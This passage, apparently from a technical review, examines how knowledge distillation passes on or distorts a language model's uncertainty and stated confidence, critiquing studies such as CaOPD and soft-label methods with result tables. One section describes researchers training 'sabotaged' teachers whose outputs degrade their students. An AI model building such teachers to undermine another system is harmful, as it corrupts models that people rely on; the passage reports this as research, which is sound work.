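The 58% is the chance that the sampled answer and the true answer are both A (0.7 × 0.7) or both B (0.3 × 0.3). The models Gekhman and colleagues trained needed many passes through the data to fit unfamiliar facts, so a student that sees each answer only once or twice is probably closer to the first row than to the second.

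Even in the first row, the uncertainty exists only in the token probabilities, and the student still writes "A" as a plain statement. The same 1,000 answers could also have come from a teacher that knew them all, so the data don't show whether the teacher was unsure. A student that couldn't tell the questions apart would again learn 70/30, but as the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described.

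### Variation within a student and between students

Cui and Pei, in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish the variation in one student's answers from the variation between students trained separately. Ideally, one student would vary as much as its teacher, and separate students would agree. In the 70/30 example, let *s* be a student's probability for A, with an average of 0.7 across students. The total variance then splits into two parts:

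$$0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]}_{\text{within a student}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(s)}_{\text{between students}}$$

If every student recovers the teacher's 70/30 split, all of the variance in answers is within students. When each student instead memorises its own sample, it is certain of its answers, but any two students contradict each other on 42% of the questions, so all of the variance is between students. Someone who trained ten students could recover the teacher's uncertainty by polling them, but a user normally has only one student.

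Cui and Pei tested this on free-text answers to biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher and ten copies of the smaller DistilGPT2 as students. After training on one sampled answer per question, the students' answers were noticeably less varied than the teacher's. They also offer a theorem about this suppression. With *q* for the teacher's distribution, *p* for a student's, *H* for entropy and averages taken over students, it states:

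$$\text{if } H(\mathbb{E}[p]) \le H(q), \text{ then } \mathbb{E}[H(p)] \le H(q)$$

The entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its parts. The students' average entropy is therefore at most the entropy of their averaged distribution, which by assumption is at most the teacher's entropy.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Students that memorise their samples satisfy it, with an average entropy of 0, but so do students that all recover the teacher's 70/30 split and lose none of its uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the students' averaged prediction has no more entropy than the teacher's, so it doesn't cover lightly trained students that average 60/40, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits compared with the teacher's 0.88. The proof holds whether there is one answer per question or several. Cui and Pei checked the assumption at six teacher temperatures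 and found that it held for at least 99.96% of prompts, though they used the spread of the answers' meanings as a stand-in for entropy.

Their other experiments gave mixed results. When they trained 20 students on one fixed set of teacher outputs, from the same starting parameters, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. They explain that the theorem doesn't apply here because fixed outputs have no entropy. But imitation data are normally fixed outputs, so this experiment is close to ordinary practice.

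Results from Cui and Pei suggest that when a teacher classifier has much uncertainty, students trained on its top label can lose a large part of it. On a task of predicting forest types from map data, the average entropy of a simple logistic model fell from 0.80 in the teacher to 0.41 in the student, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. With small neural networks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Cui and Pei concluded that the students kept most of the teacher's uncertainty. They call these differences insignificant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means overlap, but those ranges show how much entropy varies from one example to another. With 10,000 test examples, the means are accurate to about 0.003, so the loss is real. The last row of the 70/30 table shows the same loss of uncertainty with no loss of accuracy.

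### Several answers to each question

The obvious remedy is to ask the teacher more than once. If the answers are numbers with independent noise of variance σ², the average of *k* answers has variance σ²/*k*. Cui and Pei prove that in linear regression, the variance between students shrinks at the same rate. If the teacher is choosing between A and B, the share of answers that are A estimates how often it picks A. With five samples, this estimate is typically off by about 20 points, and there is a 17% chance that all five agree, which hides the teacher's uncertainty. Sentences can't be averaged, so the basic method for text averages the loss over the *k* answers.

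Variance weighting combines the teacher's estimate with the student's own and gives more weight to whichever varies less:

$$w_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{teacher}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{teacher}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{student}}}$$

If the student's variance is three times the teacher's, the teacher gets 75% of the weight. This weighting is best when both estimates are right on average. But a student that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance, so it would get all the weight.

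The table shows the results for DistilGPT2. The last column shows how well the teacher's variation on a question predicts the student's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training answers | Similarity to the reference answer | Variation in the student's answers | Match with the teacher's variation (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own answers, no teacher | – | 0.505 | 0.151 |
| One teacher answer | 0.319 | 0.678 | 0.071 |
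| Five teacher answers | 0.353 | 0.657 | 0.138 |
| Five, with averaging | 0.365 | 0.641 | 0.144 |
| Five, with variance weighting | 0.365 | 0.644 | 0.152 |

Training on five teacher answers instead of one roughly doubles how well the student matches the teacher's variation, but even the best method only does as well as a student that never saw the teacher's answers. In linear regression, more answers reduce the variance between students, but here it was 0.015 with one answer and 0.017 with five. Cui and Pei interpret the greater similarity to reference answers as less hallucination, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a false answer can closely resemble a true one.

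### Soft labels, and teachers that are too sure

Soft labels avoid the sampling problem because the student sees the full 70/30 split on every question. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, add them to ordinary fine-tuning with a weight α:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha L_{\text{soft}}$$

If the answer in the training text is A, the student's best probability for A is (1 + 0.7α)/(1 + α). That is 73% when α is 10, 85% when it is 1, and 99.7% when it is 0.01, so a small weight preserves almost none of the teacher's doubt.

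They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, then had them summarise news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. One detector checked whether the article supported the summary (consistency). Another used the model's attention to estimate how much of the summary was factual (factual rate). Each cell compares the results of ordinary fine-tuning with those at the largest α they report for that student.

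| Student and teacher | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B from 13B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B from 70B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B from 32B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Consistency rose in all six comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, but the factual rate fell in three of them. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The baseline also had no teacher, so any benefit could come from a stronger model's better predictions rather than from the smoothing. Because the student is given the article, the test measures whether it sticks to a text, not whether it can detect when its own memory is unreliable.

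Soft labels also pass on errors in the teacher's confidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had a mean confidence of 74.5% on multiple-choice questions but got 44.7% right. Its soft-label student had a confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal activations and used its probabilities as the soft labels. The student trained on these labels had a confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 21 points to 6.

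A simpler correction is to raise the teacher's temperature before distillation, as *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) proposes. Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 90/10 to two answers on questions where it is right 70% of the time. A temperature of 2.6 turns this into 70/30. But the same temperature turns 99/1 into 85/15, even on questions where the 99% was justified.

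Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, make the correction depend on the example. They first fine-tune the teacher with a reward for entropy on examples where it gives the right label a low probability, which leaves it confident on easy ones. If its top label *k* is still wrong, they move some probability from *k* to the right label *y*:

$$\delta = \min\{\,0.5\,q(k),\; 0.7\,[q(k) - q(y)]\,\}$$

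If the teacher assigns 70% to A and 30% to B, and B is right, δ is 0.28 and the student's target becomes 42% for A and 58% for B. Computing this target requires knowing the right answer, so it no longer depends only on the teacher's probabilities.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with BERT, an older type of model that classifies text well. On five classification tasks, a small student's average accuracy rose from 88.2% with ordinary soft labels to 92.5%, close to the teacher's 94.3%. On a task with 77 kinds of banking request, it rose from 80.8% to 91.2%. They report calibration error separately for wrong predictions, where it equals the mean confidence. On the banking task this was 28%, compared with at least 75% for three other distillation methods, though one of those methods did slightly better on news topics. A student that was unsure of everything would also score well on this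 measure. But the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one also rose, from 0.83 with ordinary soft labels to 0.92. They haven't extended the method to free text, where there is usually no short list of labels to correct.

### A distribution over distributions

If ten versions of a teacher average 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B, the average does not show whether they agree. Each version might assign those probabilities, or seven might assign 100% to A and three 100% to B. The disagreement in the second case suggests that the teacher has not learned enough to settle the question.

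*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) trains students to predict this disagreement too. The student outputs one positive number per label, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible ways to split probability among the labels. Outputs of 70 and 30 give the same average split as outputs of 7 and 3, but the standard deviation is about 5 points for the first pair and about 14 for the second. Training makes the splits produced by the different versions of the teacher as probable as possible under the student's Dirichlet distribution.

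The teacher was Mistral 7B queried with an ensemble of prompts. The student was also Mistral 7B, so it was no smaller, but it ran 11 to 36 times faster. The table gives the expected calibration error on four classification tasks.

| Task | Teacher | Student with ordinary probabilities | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
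| Yahoo question topics | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
| YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 |

The Dirichlet student was the best calibrated on three tasks and by far the worst on YouTube comments. When the teacher varied the model's parameters instead of the prompts, the ordinary student was better calibrated on three of the four tasks. Both students sometimes did better than their teachers, which copying can't explain. Nemani and colleagues attribute this to side effects such as stopping the training early, a decision they made using the true labels.

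The Dirichlet student also didn't preserve the distinction that motivated the method, between uncertainty from ambiguous text and uncertainty from the model's own ignorance. When models trained on Amazon reviews were tested on YouTube comments, total uncertainty rose from 0.25 in the teacher to 0.60 in the student, but the part due to disagreement, which reflects ignorance, fell from 0.08 to 0.03. The student was right to be less sure on unfamiliar text, but nearly all of its uncertainty was counted as ambiguity in the comments.

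### Following the teacher only when it is confident

*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) presents CaRE-KD, a method in which the student learns less from the teacher when the teacher is uncertain. At each token, the method compares the entropy of the two models' predictions. It uses forward KL as the loss when the teacher is at least as confident as the student, and reverse KL when the student is more confident. The switch is meant to keep a small student from spreading its probability over the many unlikely words to which an unsure teacher gives some probability.

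A second mechanism, Revival, runs each model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its predictions change. It skips the update when the teacher's predictions are unstable compared with its own recent predictions and the student's are stable compared with its own. The teacher doesn't have to be less certain than the student in absolute terms for an update to be skipped.

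The switch can work against honesty because reverse KL penalises excess certainty less than forward KL does, as in the earlier example of the year. If the teacher's probabilities are 70/30 and the student's are 95/5, the push back towards 70/30 is about two and a half times weaker under reverse KL, so the method corrects an overconfident student more slowly. In a smoother version of the switch, an extra term raises the student's confidence when the teacher is comparatively uncertain. Neither version checks whether the student's confidence is justified, and Revival may also preserve a stable mistake.

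The method modestly improves free text. With GPT-2 models of 1.5 billion and 0.1 billion parameters and fixed training texts, it scored 19.7 out of 100 for factuality from a model judge, compared with 15.6 for forward KL and 17.7 for a variant of reverse KL. A 1.5B mathematics student reached 73.9% on a school mathematics test, compared with 72.2% for the best alternative, and a coding student reached 62.4% on a programming test, compared with 60.3%. When a 3B OpenLLaMA student wrote its own training texts, the method scored slightly lower on factuality than the reverse-KL variant, at 33.8 compared with 35.3.

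Sengupta and colleagues conclude that their students are also better calibrated. Their main evidence is that the students' predictions were much more stable than the teachers', with an average instability of 0.077 against 0.52 on one set of instructions. But stable predictions aren't necessarily well calibrated, and a weaker model whose predictions vary far less than its teacher's could be overconfident. It is also unclear whether Revival rejects the right material. The teacher's factuality score was 25.2 where Revival skipped the update and 28.6 elsewhere, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

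"Uncertainty-aware" distillation can also mean adjusting how closely the student follows the teacher. In *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) learn the teacher's weight β by minimising βℓ − (*d*/2) log β, where ℓ is the disagreement between teacher and student and *d* is a constant. The best weight is *d*/(2ℓ), so the student follows the teacher less where they disagree more. This raised the accuracy of a 1.7B vision-language student by up to 4.7 points on science questions, but disagreement with a teacher doesn't show how reliable the student is.

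### Copied hedges

Even a student with perfect token probabilities may not express its doubt in words. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a fairly weak correlation between probabilistic and verbalized confidence, and for one model on one dataset it was close to zero. A student trained by imitation learns how to hedge from the teacher's text, just as the student models in Gudibande and colleagues' study learned an authoritative tone.

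A hedge such as "probably" reflects the teacher's doubt. Suppose a general-purpose teacher trains a student whose base model has read a lot of medical text. The teacher may write "possibly" before a dosage that the student knows well, then state without a hedge the result of a local election that the student has never seen. A student that learns both sentences is being trained to hedge on things it knows and to state things it doesn't know as fact. Copied hedges still have some value, since a fact that is obscure to the teacher is often obscure to the student too, but a weaker student usually needs to hedge much more often than its teacher did.

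There is some direct evidence that models learn confidence as a manner of speaking. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models a question, then asked for the probability that their answer was right. They retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability. They then estimated which examples had more influence on the stated number by comparing the direction in which each would push the model in training. In OLMo2-13B, an open model with public training data, the examples about the subject had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons, against about 59% in the 7B version. Examples that contain words like "confidence" can therefore matter more than examples about the topic, and a larger model isn't necessarily better in this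 respect. The study supports the idea of copied hedges only indirectly, because it estimates influence without retraining the model and doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

The alternative is to derive the words from the model's own record. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) cites work from 2022 in which GPT-3.5 learned to state calibrated confidence in arithmetic. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, extended the approach to other questions. Despite the name, the method has no stronger teacher:

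1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times, and the researchers count how often each answer appears.
2. They compare these frequencies with the correct answers to learn how often an answer with a given frequency is right.
3. They translate the resulting probability into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and attach it to the answer.
4. They fine-tune the model on its own labelled answers, so that it can state its confidence after a single attempt.

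Using the 70/30 teacher's record here would label A "high confidence", even if the student gave A only 35% of the time and was right about 35% of the time, in which case its own label would be "low confidence".

On MMLU, the chance that a right answer from Llama 3.2 3B had higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.55 with prompting alone to 0.74 after training. When the trained model stated its highest confidence, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the prompted model, but overall accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. For Ministral 8B, the same measure rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and accuracy fell from 64% to 60%. Matching answers are easy to count in multiple-choice questions like these, but in longer free text, researchers would first have to decide which claims mean the same thing. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025)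 provides a tool that converts hedges into confidence scores based on how people understand them, which researchers could use to compare the hedges in a student's text with its accuracy.

### Why a perfect copy is not enough

Even if a method preserved the teacher's uncertainty perfectly, the student's confidence would reflect the teacher's chance of being right rather than its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "calibration-transfer gap" for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher becomes too optimistic when the student reaches situations that the teacher could handle but the student can't. The paper adds that calibration transfer to smaller agents is still largely untested. Zhang and colleagues use the student's own success rate as the target instead of the teacher's estimate.

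A student that copies both the teacher's answers and its 70/30 splits is as well calibrated as the teacher on the questions in its training data. On new questions of the same kind, it may reproduce the 70/30 split but assign the 70% to the wrong answer. If it assigns the 70% to the right answer only half the time, an honest split would be 50/50. The student is then overconfident by 20 points, even though its entropy is still the same as the teacher's, at 0.88 bits.

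## Does learning from its own attempts make a student's confidence more honest?

On-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, doesn't by itself make a student's confidence honest. In the most direct study, students stated higher confidence after this training, although their accuracy rose even more. Their confidence became much more realistic when the researchers replaced their stated confidence during training with their own success rate. But the teacher in that study was a copy of the student that had seen the answer, and the effect of a larger teacher is less clear.

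### Why correction on its own text might help

In the example of the minor painter born in Lyon, an imitation student trains on the teacher's sentence, perhaps followed by "Confidence: 0.95". In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer, which might be that she was born in Nice, with the same confidence. If the teacher has learned the correct birthplace, it could then give 0.95 a low probability and 0.1 a high one. Over many questions, the student would learn to give low confidence for the kinds of fact it usually gets wrong.

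*Only Say What You Know* (2026) first trains a small model on examples to estimate how reliable its reasoning is and to commit only to what it rates as reliable. Small models often do this badly, so the paper then uses on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher scores the small model's own reliability estimates and answers token by token.

This only works if the teacher scores the confidence line as a judgment of what the student wrote. The teacher may instead score only how well the number fits the preceding text, as with the wrong final answer in the ice-cube example, so a high number would score well after a confident sentence.

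The loss can also be too weak where it matters most. To save computation, many developers compare the two models only on the token the student actually wrote. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, show that the gradient for that token's raw score *z* is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1-p)\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

where *p* is the student's probability for the token and *q* is the teacher's. If the student is 99% sure and the teacher gives the token 50%, the gradient is only 0.007. The push is much stronger when the student happens to write a different token, but that happens one time in a hundred. Cao and colleagues propose a loss whose gradient is simply *p* − *q*, or 0.49 in this case.

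In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, the student gave about 72% of the tokens a probability above 90%. These tokens received 2.4% of the total push under the usual loss and 46.5% under the new one. The new loss raised a 1.7B student's average on five mathematics tests from 44.4% to 51.8%, and three other teacher-student pairs gained 1 to 2 points. It also left the student with fewer near-certain tokens and a somewhat lower calibration error. But the researchers measured confidence by how many of eight attempts agreed, so the result doesn't show how the student would describe its own reliability.

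### A teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student model with privileged context added to its prompt. They used two existing methods. In SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), the context is a worked demonstration. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), it is a successful attempt from the student's current batch.

The theory compares μ(*x*), the student's chance of success from the question alone, with μ_T(*x*, *z*), the chance of success with the context. It has three propositions.

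The student can't compute the teacher's success rate from the question. If the context carries information about correctness that the question lacks, even the best function *g* of the question leaves an error:

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(x,z)-g(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_T(x,z)\mid x)\big] > 0$$

The best guess under squared error is μ(*x*), the student's own success rate.

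Privileged context also lowers entropy. With *A* for the attempt, *H* for entropy and *I* for the information that the context gives about the attempt,

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X) < H(A \mid X)$$

A student that imitates this sharper distribution becomes surer without having the information that made the teacher sure.

Finally, helpful context biases confidence upward. Developers choose demonstrations and successful attempts because they help, so on average

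$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)] > 0$$

For example, suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time with one hint and 10% with another, and the hints are equally common. The best guess for a student that can't see the hint is 40%, which is off by 30 points either way. Knowing the hint reduces the entropy of whether an attempt succeeds from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.68. If the developer uses only the good hint, the teacher's success rate is 70%, and a student that copies that rate as its confidence is 30 points too confident.

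The mathematics is sound, but it describes attempts that the teacher would write, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes them. A teacher that has the right solution in its prompt should be able to recognise a student's wrong answer. One reason it may not is that the demonstration shown to the SDFT teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher may copy that number. The experiments don't separate any such copying from the effect of seeing the solution.

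### Replacing the stated confidence

The remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues is CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation). It keeps the teacher's corrections to the reasoning but takes the confidence from the student's own results:

1. The student answers the question *K* times without the privileged context. The default is eight.
2. A verifier, such as a program that compares answers with a key, marks each attempt. The share of correct ones, $\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R(x, a_k)$, estimates the student's success rate, where *R* is 1 for a correct attempt *a*ₖ and 0 for a wrong one.
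3. The student writes another attempt, and the method replaces its stated confidence with this share.
4. The method makes the same replacement in the teacher's context.
5. The student and teacher both score the revised text, and training minimises the reverse KL divergence as usual.

If three of eight attempts are right, the student learns to write 0.375 as its confidence. The confidence line comes last, so changing it hardly affects the corrections to the reasoning. The method recomputes the success rate during training, as the student improves. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the estimate adds little computation, but SDFT has to generate extra attempts.

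With one attempt per question, the target can only be 0 or 1, and the students stayed overconfident with fewer than eight attempts. Even eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, typically off by about 17 percentage points when the true rate is 40%. Right and wrong attempts at the same question also get the same target, whereas Hager and colleagues' method gives each answer its own label.

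The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions (the "Science Q&A" test) and on a test of choosing and calling software tools.

| Training | Science accuracy | Science confidence | Science gap | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use confidence | Tool-use gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 |
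| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 | 66.2% | 97.3% | +31.1 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 | 70.9% | 65.2% | −5.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but the gap shrinks in their own table. On the science questions, SDFT raised stated confidence from 0.897 to 0.972, but accuracy rose by 18 points, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Confidence rose and the gap shrank in all eight combinations of model, task and method, including those with a second model, Olmo-3-7B, though the gap sometimes shrank by less than a point.

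In one case, the training did a different kind of harm. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen stated almost complete certainty about nearly everything. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.085, so its stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check. With CaOPD, that chance was 0.56. For example, when asked to retrieve a Bible verse, the SDFT student called the right tool with settings the user hadn't asked for and stated a confidence of 1.0. The CaOPD student made nearly the same mistake but stated a confidence of 0.10.

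Across the eight combinations, CaOPD lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points and raised it by as much as 4.7. But the small gaps in the table make its calibration look better than it is. On tool use, the SDFT student with CaOPD had a gap of only −0.7 points but a calibration error of 0.228, because its overconfidence on some answers offset its underconfidence on others. Its Brier score was 0.242, which is worse than the 0.21 that a student with the same accuracy would have scored if it gave every answer 71% confidence, although that student couldn't have ranked its answers. With SDPO, CaOPD beat this baseline in all four combinations.

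### New subjects and missing answer keys

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one task and tested it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Science | SDFT | 36.7% | 96.1% | 0.599 | 0.353 |
| Tool use | Science | SDFT with CaOPD | 44.3% | 33.4% | 0.358 | 0.348 |
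| Science | Tool use | SDFT | 66.2% | 99.1% | 0.329 | 0.166 |
| Science | Tool use | SDFT with CaOPD | 64.7% | 95.4% | 0.307 | 0.332 |

The paper describes CaOPD as teaching a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into a reliable number. The table only weakly supports this. The student trained on tool use became much less confident on science questions, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The student trained on science questions got better at telling them apart on tool use, but was still more than 30 points overconfident.

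They also report that CaOPD prevents "calibration forgetting" when a model trains on one task and then another. After training on tool use and then science, the CaOPD model had a calibration error of 0.126 on science, compared with 0.513 for SDFT. But science was the last task it trained on, so this doesn't show whether it stayed calibrated on tool use.

CaOPD needs a way to check answers. Where there is no verifier, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how many of the student's attempts agree with an answer the teacher wrote using its privileged context. With this substitute, calibration error rose slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. But both tasks had reference solutions to put in the teacher's prompt. Without them, the teacher could make the same mistakes as the student, and the student would then learn high confidence in a wrong answer.

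### Does the result extend to a larger teacher?

All the teachers in that study were the student itself with extra context. A larger teacher's extra knowledge is in its weights, so the study's propositions don't all apply to it equally well. Without privileged context, a fixed teacher's success rate depends only on the question, so a student could in principle learn to predict that rate, even if a small one can't in practice. A larger teacher also doesn't always have lower entropy, since extra knowledge may reveal that a question is harder than it looks.

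The upward bias carries over, since a larger teacher is usually right more often than its student. We don't know how far on-policy distillation makes the student copy the teacher's confidence, because a larger teacher could also assign low probability to the student's wrong answers.

*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a teacher's greater ability, which a student can learn, and its extra information, which the student can only mimic. When only the teacher had hints, the student improved slightly faster at first but later got worse, while the entropy of its predictions collapsed. The same happened when only the student had hints. When both had them, the student improved less than in ordinary on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference in information. That difference is absent when a larger teacher gets no hints, which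 is a reason not to expect the same collapse in ordinary distillation from a larger teacher.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the more privileged information the teacher's context contains, the less often the self-distilled student expresses uncertainty. Students trained on science, tool use and coding became more accurate as they hedged less, whereas students trained on mathematics became less accurate. In both cases, readers get fewer warnings that an answer may be wrong.

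He, Li and Chen (2026), in *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, studied these words with a teacher that was both larger and better informed than the student. They had Qwen3-8B score the reasoning of a 1.7B student with and without extra context, and counted a token as affected if its log-probability changed by more than 0.01. When the extra context was a correct reference solution, it affected 97% of the occurrences of "maybe" and "however" and 90% of those of "wait", but fewer than 10% of the occurrences of most digits. The threshold is low, but the probability of "maybe" typically changed by a factor of about 1.8, up or down.

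The changes had little to do with whether the context was true. When the researchers gave the teacher a wrong final answer instead of the right one, the affected tokens moved in the same direction 89% of the time. Telling the teacher to reason carefully or to answer quickly affected 30% of all tokens. A student may therefore change how often it writes "maybe" because of the teacher's prompt, even if its chance of being right hasn't changed. He and colleagues remove the part of the signal that this variation could explain. Training on the remaining 52–65% gave better mathematics results than ordinary on-policy distillation.

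### What the student learns about uncertainty

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked what a student learns from a separate teacher that has no privileged context. They first tested whether the student needs a teacher that can solve the training problems. For each student, they chose 7,000 problems that two teachers had both solved and 7,000 that both had failed, based on one attempt per teacher. The table shows how much each student's average score on six mathematics competitions changed.

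| Student | Teacher | Change after problems both teachers failed | Change after problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher but hardly at all on whether that teacher had solved the problems. Both successful teachers had extra reinforcement learning in mathematics, and one was no bigger than its student.

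Yang and colleagues argue that these teachers pass on where to branch, or when to keep several continuations open during reasoning. They measured this by the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position in the student's text. In successful runs, the student's entropies came to rise and fall with the teacher's, and in one example the correlation increased from 0.85 to 0.99.

To test whether this caused the improvement, they built an artificial teacher. It ranked the possible tokens at every position in the same order as the student, but they sharpened or flattened its probabilities to match JustRL's entropy. Although this teacher's first choice was always the same as the student's, training on it raised the student's average by 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 for JustRL itself.

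On-policy distillation can transfer the teacher's pattern of uncertainty, which imitating single answers does not. But this pattern is an imperfect guide to how sure the student is of its final answer, which is what a reader needs to know. A model can hesitate between starting a step with "let" or "suppose" and still be sure of the answer. And since the student learned as much from problems its teacher had failed, there is little reason to expect it to be less certain when it is wrong. The experiments covered only mathematics, with students of under 2 billion parameters and teachers of at most 8 billion.

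### When the teacher prefers the wrong answer

A teacher may even push the student towards the student's own wrong attempts. Zhan and colleagues generated 16 attempts per question from small Gemma and Qwen students and compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. They counted how often the wrong attempt had the lower distillation loss, meaning that training would treat it as closer to what the teacher would write.

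| Type of question | Gemma-3-4B student, 12B and 27B teachers | Qwen3-1.7B student, 8B to 32B teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22–27% | 35–39% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 39% | 32–37% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 28% | 47–50% |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 38% | 60–66% |

Larger teachers were only slightly better, and on the graduate-level questions the 32B Qwen teacher ranked wrong attempts above correct ones more often than the 8B one did. Length may explain part of this, because the loss adds up over all the tokens in an attempt and so tends to be lower for short ones. Still, the mistakes were most common on knowledge-heavy questions, where a small student most needs to learn when it is wrong.

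The overconfident hallucinations in the same study came from students of sabotaged teachers, which Zhan and colleagues had rewarded for writing text to which a small model would assign low probability. A 12B Gemma teacher trained this way still solved 65% of a set of mathematics problems, but its 4B student's score fell from 41% to 17%. With the original teacher, the student's score rose to 50%. The researchers hypothesize that the sabotaged teachers' students inherited a habit of guessing from reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this separately.

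### Rewarding calibration or abstention

Reinforcement learning can tie confidence to the student's own results without a teacher. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and loses the squared difference between its stated confidence *c* and the outcome. If it is right with probability μ, its expected reward is

$$\mu - \big[\mu(1-c)^2 + (1-\mu)c^2\big]$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its true chance of success, μ. That maximum is μ², so the model still gains by being right more often. In theory, such a reward shouldn't reduce accuracy.

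In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, learning from its own attempts did make the student's confidence more honest. RLCR uses a reward based on the Brier score, and CAR uses a different penalty for confident mistakes. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, rewarded only correct answers. The figures are for Qwen3-8B on the science questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Right answer ranked above wrong |
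|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.184 | 0.522 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.546 |
| CAR | 61.6% | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.645 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.177 | 0.571 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.669 |

RLCR was about as well calibrated as CaOPD but much less accurate. With Olmo, its calibration error on science was 0.229, against 0.241 for CaOPD. Zhang and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves and had to adapt CAR to their set-up, so tuning the rewards more carefully might reduce the loss in accuracy.

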